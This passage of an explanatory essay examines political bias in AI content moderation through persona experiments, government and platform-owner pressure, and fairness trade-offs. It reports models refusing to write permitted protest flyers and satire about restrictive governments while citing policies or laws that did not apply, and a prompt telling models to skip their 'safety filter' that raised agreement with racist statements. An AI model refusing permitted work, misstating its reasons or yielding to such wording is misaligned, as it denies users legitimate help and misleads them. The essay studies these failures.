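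The test used template sentences in English, which lack the sarcasm and coded language of real posts. It also treated every hostile sentence as hate speech, including those that began with "some". These choices may affect how high the scores are, but they don't explain why the same words scored differently for different groups.

### What political questionnaires measure

Many claims about a model's politics come from questionnaires, most often the Political Compass Test. Respondents rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Studies have repeatedly placed large models in the libertarian-left quadrant.

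Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how stable measurements of models' political leanings are. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each setting. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all changed the result considerably. When one version of the prompt included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", the models' average agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, which makes it hard to call either answer a model's real opinion.

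A score near the centre can also be misleading. Debevc and colleagues balanced the order of the answers so that a model choosing at random, or always picking the first option, would score at the centre. The smallest Gemma model scored close to it, and further tests suggested it was barely responding to the statements. An evaluator who looked only at its score might have recommended it as the politically neutral choice.

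The same researchers tested whether a model's position on the compass affects its moderation. They told models to adopt personas, or characters with particular political views. For Gemma 3 12B, a free-market persona moved the economic score from −2.73 to 6.94 and a Marxist persona moved it to −7.42, a range that covers most of the scale. When the models estimated the probability that posts were hateful, the persona's ideology had a detectable but much smaller effect. The choice of model had a larger effect. With no persona, the largest Gemma model caught 80% of the hateful posts about Black people and the smallest Qwen model caught 30%.

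On average, the models were best at separating hateful from harmless posts when they were about LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and worst when they were about women, Black people, Muslims or white people. A general preference for the left or the right would not produce that order.

### Personas and the balance of errors

Debevc and colleagues measured how much a persona matters overall, but a small overall effect can still have a consistent political direction. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They started with 200,000 machine-written descriptions of people, which, according to the University of Queensland (2026), ranged from schoolteachers and musicians to sports stars and political activists. Six open models, three for text and three that also handle images, took the Political Compass Test once as each character.

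For each model, the researchers then picked 400 personas with extreme results, 100 from each corner of the compass. They also made a second selection, with 200 from the far left and 200 from the far right of the economic axis. A persona's politics therefore came from the answers a model gave while playing it, and its description didn't have to mention politics. While playing these personas, the text models judged 10,000 posts from a collection about identity groups and 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, and the image models judged 458 memes.

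Personas barely changed most models' accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B classified 78.0% of the identity posts correctly without a persona and an average of 78.3% with one. The main exception was a small image model, whose accuracy on memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. The table shows how the two larger text models' errors changed.

| Persona | Llama 70B: precision | Recall | Posts flagged | Qwen 2.5 32B: precision | Recall | Posts flagged |
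|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 51.1% | 73.8% | 31.5% | 55.5% | 74.2% | 29.1% |
| Authoritarian left | 49.8% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 56.2% | 72.7% | 28.2% |
| Libertarian right | 50.0% | 80.9% | 35.2% | 56.6% | 73.5% | 28.3% |
| Libertarian left | 49.5% | 83.5% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 79.6% | 32.5% |

Per 10,000 posts, Llama caught about 210 more hateful posts with libertarian-left personas than with authoritarian-right ones, but it also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless posts. The two effects nearly cancel out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point. The result is much like lowering the threshold for flagging a post.

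Civelli and colleagues conclude that left-leaning personas are more likely to call content harmful. This is true on average for five of the six models, but it simplifies the results. With Llama, libertarian-right personas flagged slightly more posts than authoritarian-left ones, so the social axis mattered at least as much as the economic one. With Qwen, authoritarian-left personas flagged the fewest posts, and only libertarian-left personas flagged noticeably more than the others.

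Other results are mixed. *SubData* (2024), which tested three models, also found that left-leaning personas flagged more hate speech than right-leaning ones, whichever group the statements targeted. The models again differed more than the personas did. Averaged over both kinds of persona, Llama flagged 49% of the statements, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier test by Civelli's group with a single image model, found that ideology had a fairly minor effect even when the prompt emphasised it.

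### Attacks on political groups

The 688 Reddit posts gave clearer results. Annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so a model's recall is the share it flagged. The table compares left and right personas using odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that left personas flagged posts more often.

| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
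| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The smallest model flagged more attacks with a left persona than with a right one, whoever the target was. The two larger models flagged more attacks on a political side when given a persona from that side. Llama 70B flagged 61% of attacks on left-wingers when given a left persona and 41% when given a right one. For attacks on Republicans, the figures were 56% and 68%. If the pattern carries over to milder posts, a right persona would make the model more likely to remove "Conservatives are poisoning our schools" than the same post about progressives. Human annotators' politics also predict some of their labels, so the larger models may be imitating a human tendency.

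Every post in the test was hateful, so a higher flagging rate means fewer mistakes. Personas on each side recognised more of the hatred aimed at their own camp than of the hatred aimed at the other. Without harmless posts, the test can't show whether the personas would also remove fair criticism of their own side, which would be a more worrying fault. The ratios compare one persona with another, so they don't show which side the models resemble when they have no persona.

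Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with a model's size. The evidence is thin because they had only three text models, one of them from a different family. However, agreement between personas on the political posts also supports the claim. For Llama 70B, agreement was 0.58 between personas in the same corner of the compass and 0.41 between those in different corners, where 1 is perfect. The gap was smaller for Llama 8B, with figures of 0.65 and 0.56.

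These experiments show that one model can apply several standards of harm and that a short description can change which one it uses. They don't describe ordinary moderation, since a platform has little reason to tell its moderation system that it is a Marxist or a nationalist. But such a description might get into a prompt by accident. For example, the volunteers who run a forum for conservative parents could tell a model to judge posts as a member of their community would, and they might think of that instruction as context rather than politics.

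### Models without safety training

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that "uncensored" models, which have little or no safety training, were less accurate on hate speech than models with more of it. The uncensored models scored 64.1% on a strict measure of accuracy, and the others scored 69.0%. Political personas also changed the uncensored models' verdicts more, although some people expect these models to judge posts more neutrally because they regard safety training as the source of political bias.

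This casts doubt on the idea that uncensored models are neutral. If a model's verdicts change easily with the viewpoint in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt has more power over them, and an operator with a political aim would find such a model easier to use. Removing safety training also doesn't undo the effects of pre-training. Ceron and colleagues found that, on most issues, OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before any post-training as it did afterwards, although models at that stage answer less consistently. An uncensored model may therefore still have a political leaning of its own.

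The accuracy gap is weaker evidence than the difference in resistance. The paper's 2025 preprint reported accuracies of 78.7% and 64.1%, a gap of almost 15 points that shrank to 5 in the published version. Accuracy also depends on the annotators' labels. The published version also warns that it compares models as companies release them. These models may differ in more than their safety training, so safety training may not be the cause of either result.

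A model that resists personas can still be politically biased, since a fixed leaning would also make it ignore a persona that contradicted it. The preprint describes safety training as "a strong ideological anchor". An anchored model is useful to a platform because an audit of its verdicts is more likely to remain valid after someone edits the prompt. Finding out whether the anchor's position is acceptable would require a separate test with matched posts about both sides.

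### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. Civelli and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Fasching and Lelkes used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most tests of newer models cover tasks similar to moderation rather than moderation itself.

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose which posts to show. The models repeatedly picked ten posts out of a hundred, for a total of 540,000 selections. On posts from Twitter/X, they chose left-leaning authors more often than those authors' share of the pool would predict, even though right-leaning authors were the largest group. Changing the instructions, for instance from "engaging" to "informative" or "neutral", mostly didn't remove the pattern. Choosing posts to show is a different task from finding harmful ones, and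 the models may have favoured other features of the left-leaning authors' posts. But platforms also demote posts, and a preference like this would matter in those decisions even if every removal were fair.

In other work, a model's leaning made little difference to the findings. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used a GPT model to label news broadcasts and repeated the work with four other models. These included Grok 4.1 Fast, from a family that earlier studies had described as conservative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from a family they had described as more neutral. The models' labels differed in political orientation, roughly in line with the earlier studies, but all four reproduced the main findings. A constant shift to one side cancels out when a researcher compares averages for two channels, but in moderation it can still decide whether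 a borderline post stays up.

A model's judgment may also depend on who is speaking. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites a study in which AI assistants rated social media posts by Republicans as less accurate. Because the posts differed, that result could reflect prejudice, real differences in accuracy or both. AlDahoul and Zaki avoided this problem by giving models the same fact-checked claim from the same invented user and changing only the user's job, for example from line cook to accountant.

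One study compared models before and after post-training. Only Tülu 3, a published post-training method, made models more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, and the effect was smaller than one percentage point. None of the seven commercial models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, doubted these users more. Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B and the Tülu version start from the same pre-trained model, but only the Tülu version became more suspicious. The test was about class, not party, but it shows that post-training can introduce a leaning in how a model treats different speakers, without any change to the pre-training text.

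## Governments and owners that set the definition of harm

A politically neutral model will still give slanted verdicts if it faithfully applies a slanted rule. The rule may come from the platform's owner, from a law, or from officials who pressure a company without passing a law. Swapping one group's name for another in a test post can reveal the slant, but it can't show who wanted it.

Language models make this kind of control easier. An owner who wanted thousands of human moderators to enforce a new rule had to train them, and some might object or talk to a journalist. Under policy-as-prompt, editing one sentence can change every later moderation decision, and very few people need to see the edit.

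### Legal duties

Some laws state what platforms must take down, such as images of child abuse. Newer laws require platforms to reduce the risk of harm, let them choose much of the method, and allow fines if they do too little. Fines can lower the cost-based threshold, which is the probability of a violation at which a platform removes a post. If fines make missing a violation 19 times as bad for the platform as removing a permitted post, instead of nine times, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%, and the platform removes more permitted posts under the same written rules. This example overstates the effect of laws that punish badly run systems, because under those laws a single missed post costs the company little. But a company that can't tell how much moderation will satisfy the regulator has a reason to do more than the law requires.

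The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, and the Act itself doesn't list forbidden opinions.

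Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that the Act amounts to censorship. They said duties as vague as protecting "civic discourse" lead companies to remove lawful political speech, and to do so worldwide because a single global rulebook is cheaper to run. Critics also cite a public letter from August 2024 in which Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, warned Elon Musk about harmful content just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter.

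The Commission replies that the Act also protects speech, since platforms must respect freedom of expression, explain their removals and let users appeal. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of the charges was about failing to remove posts. Later that month, the US government barred Breton and four Europeans who campaign or work against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

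Defenders can also cite the Commission's figure that platforms take 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a platform that rewrote its terms to please the regulator would record the resulting removals as enforcement of its own rules. Better evidence would be a specific rule against lawful speech that a platform adopted because of the Act.

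### Australia's duty of care

Australia's parliament passed a similar law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. The vote was 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The Labor government got the bill through the Senate by making a deal with the Greens, whose amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Platforms must write annual risk assessments and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). Users also gain a right to sue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

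The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) listed what counted as "seriously harmful". Most of the list is hard to call partisan, such as child sexual abuse, death threats, encouragement of suicide and support for listed terrorist organisations. But it also covers material that encourages a criminal offence, which on a literal reading includes an invitation to a sit-in that illegally blocks a road.

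A separate list of material harmful to children included anything that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality". A model given this phrase as its policy would have to decide whether a sermon on a husband's authority over his wife is hostile to gender equality. Progressive and conservative Australians would probably give different answers.

The draft also let the communications minister add any material she was satisfied "may cause serious harm". The opposition Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that protecting children was no excuse for giving politicians sweeping control over lawful speech and political debate. In October the minister reduced her powers in a revised bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026).

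The concession didn't satisfy the critics. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the final bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The American ambassador said that vague definitions of harm and such large penalties would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argues that the dangers to children are now well known and that companies should be responsible for preventing them. He also told Parliament that the law lets Australians choose what they see, instead of "someone in the United States deciding".

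Some academics thought the draft defined harm too narrowly. In an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), they argued that the duty probably wouldn't cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the EU's Act.

Most of the draft's list concerns grave harm, which supports the government on that point. The critics have a better case about incentives. Under the draft, a company deciding which precautions were reasonable had to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against factors such as cost and privacy. Freedom of expression wasn't among the listed factors, though the list wasn't exhaustive. If companies are penalized only for protecting users too little, their safest response to a doubtful post is to remove it.

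### Informal pressure

In 2021, officials in the Biden White House and federal health agencies repeatedly pressed platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. That July, President Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and lower courts found that some officials had probably coerced the companies.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). It held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the government's pressure caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to cause more. The Court didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful. Earlier that year, it had held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech.

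The officials' defenders argue that a government must be able to warn companies about false medical claims in an epidemic. The platforms had already begun restricting such claims, and they sometimes refused the officials' requests. The plaintiffs' supporters answer that a company can't treat a request as ordinary advice when the people making it could regulate the company. In a letter to Congress in August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta, and that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own.

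The Trump administration has pressed platforms too. In October 2025, Facebook removed a group that shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Attorney General Pam Bondi said people were using the group to target agents. Civil liberties advocates replied that people have a right to report what police do in public. Meta said the group broke its rule against coordinating harm. A company can usually find one of its own rules to fit an official's request, and the removal then looks like ordinary enforcement in its records.

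Governments can also influence models through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Guidance issued in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order doesn't regulate how private platforms moderate content.

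Supporters say that taxpayers shouldn't pay for models that distort facts to suit an ideology. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew historical figures, such as America's founders, as people of the wrong race. Opponents note that the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological bias, so the government's test of neutrality may lean to the right. The order could also affect moderation outside government, because a developer that changes its general model to win federal contracts may sell the same model to a platform that uses it to moderate content.

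### Owners' choices

In 2019 the Guardian obtained moderation guidelines from TikTok, the video app then wholly controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. The China Project's *TikTok censorship instructions* lists Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has outlawed, among the banned subjects. Another rule banned criticism of the "policies, social rules of any country". That wording treats left and right, and all countries, alike, but it favours whoever is in power. ByteDance replied that newer guidelines didn't name specific countries or issues.

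More leaked rules appeared in 2020. They required moderators to stop livestreams that harmed "national honor" or showed state bodies such as the police, and to suppress videos by people who looked poor, disabled or unattractive. A TikTok spokesman told The Intercept that most of the livestream rules were out of use or had never been in place, but wouldn't say which. The company has described its early guidelines as attempts to reduce conflict and bullying on a growing platform. Even if that was the aim, the rules took away the audience of the people TikTok wanted to protect.

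Researchers disagree about whether TikTok has favoured Beijing. The Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology concluded in 2023 that the app wasn't exporting Chinese censorship. The same year, a group linked to Rutgers University found that subjects sensitive for China were suspiciously rare on it, though a critic pointed out that the comparison included years before TikTok existed. After a new company took over the American app in January 2026, users began to suspect a different slant. Some couldn't send messages containing the word "Epstein", and others reported trouble with posts critical of President Trump, problems that TikTok blamed on a power failure.

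In June 2023 Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), wrote that the platform considered "cis" and "cisgender" to be slurs. The words describe people whose gender matches their sex at birth. By May 2024 some users who typed them saw a warning that the post might contain a slur, though they could still publish it. X's rules already forbade harassing people with repeated slurs, so Musk's announcement extended the rule to these words without changing its text.

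Some people take "cisgender" as an insult, and moderators often rely on how the people a word describes feel about it when deciding whether it is a slur. But many others use the word as a neutral description, including of themselves, and the warning didn't distinguish between the uses. Two months before Musk's announcement, X had also deleted a policy line that forbade deliberately misgendering transgender people. A platform that objects to an unwanted label for one group but not for the other has a skewed definition of harm, unless it can show that the first label does more damage.

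In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and cut many of the restrictions. The policy still banned calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion, but now allowed it on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Meta cited political and religious debate as the reason. A user could therefore write that gay people are mentally ill but not that Christians are. Meta could have avoided this slant by allowing the insult for every group or for none.

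Meta's defence was that people should be able to say on Facebook what politicians can say in Congress. Legislatures were debating gender and immigration, and Meta believed its old rules had kept ordinary users out of those debates. Meta also estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, and said its filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. These are strong arguments for looser rules but weaker ones for this exception, because people can oppose same-sex marriage or argue about access to bathrooms without calling anyone ill.

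The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed cases at Meta, criticised how the company made the change. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* quotes the Board's complaint that Meta announced the new policy "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta hadn't published any assessment of the policy's effect on human rights, and the Board called for one.

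That week the Board allowed provocative posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and sport and ruled against posts that supported anti-Muslim riots in Britain, so its decisions don't fit a simple left-right pattern. Its co-chair, Paolo Carozza, described a standard close to Mill's narrow view, telling the newspaper that the Board restricts speech when it sees a substantial connection to "tangible harm".

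*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that language models now do much of Meta's moderation and that some employees warn of errors with political consequences. The company denies political bias.

### Models that won't criticise governments

A government may also influence a model without giving an order, if the model has learned to treat criticism of that government as dangerous. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested this with ten models from six companies. In March 2026, the researchers asked the models to make a protest flyer against a leader or institution and write a satirical limerick about one.

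The study measures what models will write. Its relevance to moderation depends on whether the same caution affects how they judge posts, which the Board didn't test. A model that won't draft criticism of a king might still correctly classify someone else's criticism as allowed.

The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place they named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. They collected 13,524 responses, including those to five other prompts that asked for opinions or for material about violence.

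The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
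| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was fairly cautious about everyone, while Gemini 3 Pro was cautious almost only about governments that punish their critics. An average refusal rate would hide that difference.

Some models cited policies they didn't follow, or laws that didn't apply, when they refused requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once on the grounds that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch in almost all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, even though the requests came from an address in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons aren't a reliable account of why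 it refused.

The Board suggests several possible causes. Models may absorb biases from their training text, post-training may make them more cautious, and companies may restrict answers because they fear legal trouble or government pressure. The study can't distinguish between these causes. A company-wide policy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since one of the two Gemini models refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none.

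The refusals about Taiwan are also hard to explain by local law. People there can criticise their president freely, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China.

The opinion prompts suggest that concern for safety plays a part. Models refused 41% of these prompts for places with restrictive governments and the same share for places with permissive ones. When they answered, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest if the government was restrictive. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the same answers about permissive governments. Such advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but a moderation model that put safety first in the same way could remove criticism of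 a government because that government might punish the critic.

The study used only seven prompts, all in English. The researchers reached the models through developer interfaces with the cloud providers' optional safety filters off, so ordinary chatbot users might get different results. They also counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral or flattering. After they accounted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but with only ten places, the plausible range was 2.75 to 27. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the models tested was Meta's. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

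### How location and language change the answer

The Board deliberately kept the user's location and language constant. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied both in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages, reaching the online models through connections in 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 responses.

The researchers use "moderation" to describe what a model will write, not which posts it would remove. They counted outright refusals as hard moderation, and evasions, heavy disclaimers or false information as soft moderation. Soft moderation is very broad. When someone wrote that gay people are a burden to society and Gemini disagreed, the researchers counted the reply as moderated.

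Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. The mix of models available there could account for some or all of the gap, which may have little to do with how models treat Russians. Only three of the eight online models were available in Russia. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of all the models tested, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest.

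Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its answers to statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the connection was in India, about 35% in Germany and about 29% in Brazil. The researchers didn't repeat each query, so some of the variation may be random. Still, a platform that tests a model from its head office might not see how it behaves elsewhere.

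Moderation rates also varied by language, at 33.8% of responses in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. Zulu had the most soft moderation, while German had the most outright refusals. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are overcautious in Zulu because they see little of it in training. The models may instead have misunderstood the machine-translated statements. The researchers counted irrelevant answers and requests for clarification as soft moderation, so such misunderstandings could have raised the rate.

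Answers to statements about China showed the clearest sign of a government's influence. DeepSeek's online model moderated 47.2% of these answers, compared with 20.4% for the other online models. Among models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the Chinese ones moderated 36% and the others 22.3%. When asked about the persecution of Uyghurs, Alibaba's Qwen 3 repeated the Chinese government's position that there had never been re-education camps in Xinjiang. The researchers ran Qwen 3 in Germany, so a filter on a Chinese server could not have produced the answer. A platform that downloads such a model to avoid outside control could still bring the government's position into its moderation, even if no one wrote that position into the platform's policy.

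## How to tell biased moderation from unequal rule-breaking

Accusations of bias usually start from a gap in how often a platform removes two groups' posts. This gap can come from unequal treatment or from unequal rule-breaking.

### Two groups of posts

Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 posts on each of two platforms. On the first, which is even-handed, 6% of group A's posts and 2% of group B's break the rules. The classifier catches 80% of each group's violations and wrongly removes 2% of each group's permitted posts. On the second, which is biased, 4% of each group's posts break the rules, but the classifier is harsher on group A. It catches 95% of group A's violations and 65% of group B's, and wrongly removes 3% of group A's permitted posts and 1% of group B's.

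| Platform | Group | Violations | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Total removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | A | 600 | 480 | 188 | 668 | 72% |
| Even-handed | B | 200 | 160 | 196 | 356 | 45% |
| Biased | A | 400 | 380 | 288 | 668 | 57% |
| Biased | B | 400 | 260 | 96 | 356 | 73% |

The removal totals are identical, so nobody could use them to tell the two platforms apart.

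Group B could still complain about the even-handed platform. If every removal were appealed and the reviewers made no mistakes, group B would win 55% of its appeals and group A 28%. The classifier has the same error rates for both groups. Its precision is lower for group B only because a smaller share of that group's posts break the rules.

Equal removal totals wouldn't prove fairness either. The even-handed platform would have to leave up at least 244 of group A's 600 violations to cut that group's removals to 356, while missing only 40 violations in group B.

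### Fairness criteria that conflict

Researchers worked out the general form of this problem during a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

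Both claims could be true, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If p is the prevalence in a group, then

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

When two groups have different prevalence but the same precision and recall, their false-alarm rates must differ. To raise group B's precision to group A's 72% while keeping recall at 80%, the even-handed platform would have to cut group B's wrongful removals from 196 to about 63, a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. Permitted posts from group A would then be about three times as likely to be removed as permitted posts from group B.

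Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Applied to moderation, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that forbidden posts get the same average score in both groups, and that permitted posts do too. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or both groups break the rule at the same rate. A method can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions is nearly true. The proof covers human decision-makers as well as software. Since no moderator is perfect and two political camps seldom break a rule at exactly the same rate, a critic can nearly always find some reasonable measure by which a platform is biased.

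A platform therefore has to choose which goal to pursue. Equal removal rates are the hardest to defend when rule-breaking differs, and Chouldechova sets that criterion aside for defendants as difficult to justify. Equal false-alarm rates seem the best choice for moderation, because they protect people who follow the rules from being penalised for what others in their group do. But a platform that applies one threshold to calibrated scores will generally get unequal false-alarm rates, and it might need a separate threshold for each group to equalise them. Conservatives and progressives whose posts had the same score would then get different verdicts, which many people would also call bias.

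### Suspensions after the 2020 US election

The best-known attempt to separate bias from behaviour is a study by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues, published in *Nature* in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Donald Trump and half supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

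The Trump group had also shared more links to low-quality news. To measure quality, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness. Critics suspect fact-checkers of leaning left. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the researchers therefore also collected ratings from a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Americans. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample shared four times as many low-quality links as the median Biden supporter. The Trump group still shared far more when only the Republicans' ratings were counted. The panel wasn't simply marking down right-leaning papers, since it rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail fairly highly.

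The researchers then simulated a politically neutral policy that gave users a 1% chance of suspension each time they shared a low-quality link. The policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters, according to the result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. A rule that ignores politics can therefore produce a large political gap in suspensions.

The real gap was larger, at 4.4 to 1. The simulation can't explain the difference, because its ratio depends on the assumed 1%. The researchers estimated that accounts in the Trump group were also more likely to be bots. After the Capitol riot in January 2021, Twitter removed tens of thousands of accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, which would have widened the gap. Bias may have widened it too. MIT Sloan goes too far in saying that the gap "should not be attributed to partisan bias", since it also concedes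 that the analysis doesn't rule bias out. The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that the gap alone doesn't prove bias.

### Who decides what counts as low quality

Reason raises the objection that "misinformation" is a vague category that can hide a bias against certain opinions, and considers the balanced panel a good answer. The panel answers much of the objection, but its members rated whole sites, so a true story from a distrusted site counted as a low-quality link. They may also have distrusted some sites because they had never heard of them.

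*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids both problems by using Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 19,569 English-language notes in the study met this test. Of these, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, even though Democrats posted more on X overall.

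Democrats might have written more of the notes and aimed them at Republicans. But if they had written many unfair ones, raters should have rejected notes on Republicans more often. Instead, 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. Misleading posts by Democrats may still have escaped more often, because raters can reject unfair notes but can't make up for notes that nobody wrote. The size of the gap also depends on the method used to infer each user's party. Two simpler methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

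The gap between left and right varies by country. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examined politicians' tweets from 2016 to 2022. It found that Republicans in Congress shared more and more links to untrustworthy sites, while the differences between left and right in Germany and Britain were smaller and fairly steady. A fair moderation system could therefore produce a large political gap in enforcement in one country and a small one in another.

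A harder objection concerns the choice to make misinformation an offence. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* includes a survey of 3,057 people about what would make them mute, block or unfollow someone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would do this over content that was false, nasty, racist or sexist, while Republicans were more likely to say so about "woke" content. A platform that forbids only what Democrats mainly object to may therefore suspend more Republicans, even if its moderators apply the rules fairly.

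That doesn't make the two lists equally good candidates for rules. "Woke" opinions are hard to count as a harm on either Feinberg's or Waldron's account, while racist abuse clearly counts on Waldron's. But Feinberg's narrow account would also exclude much of the Democrats' list, including merely nasty content. Ratings from a balanced panel can show that people in both parties distrust the same websites, but not that a platform should punish anyone for linking to them.

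### Removals that users report

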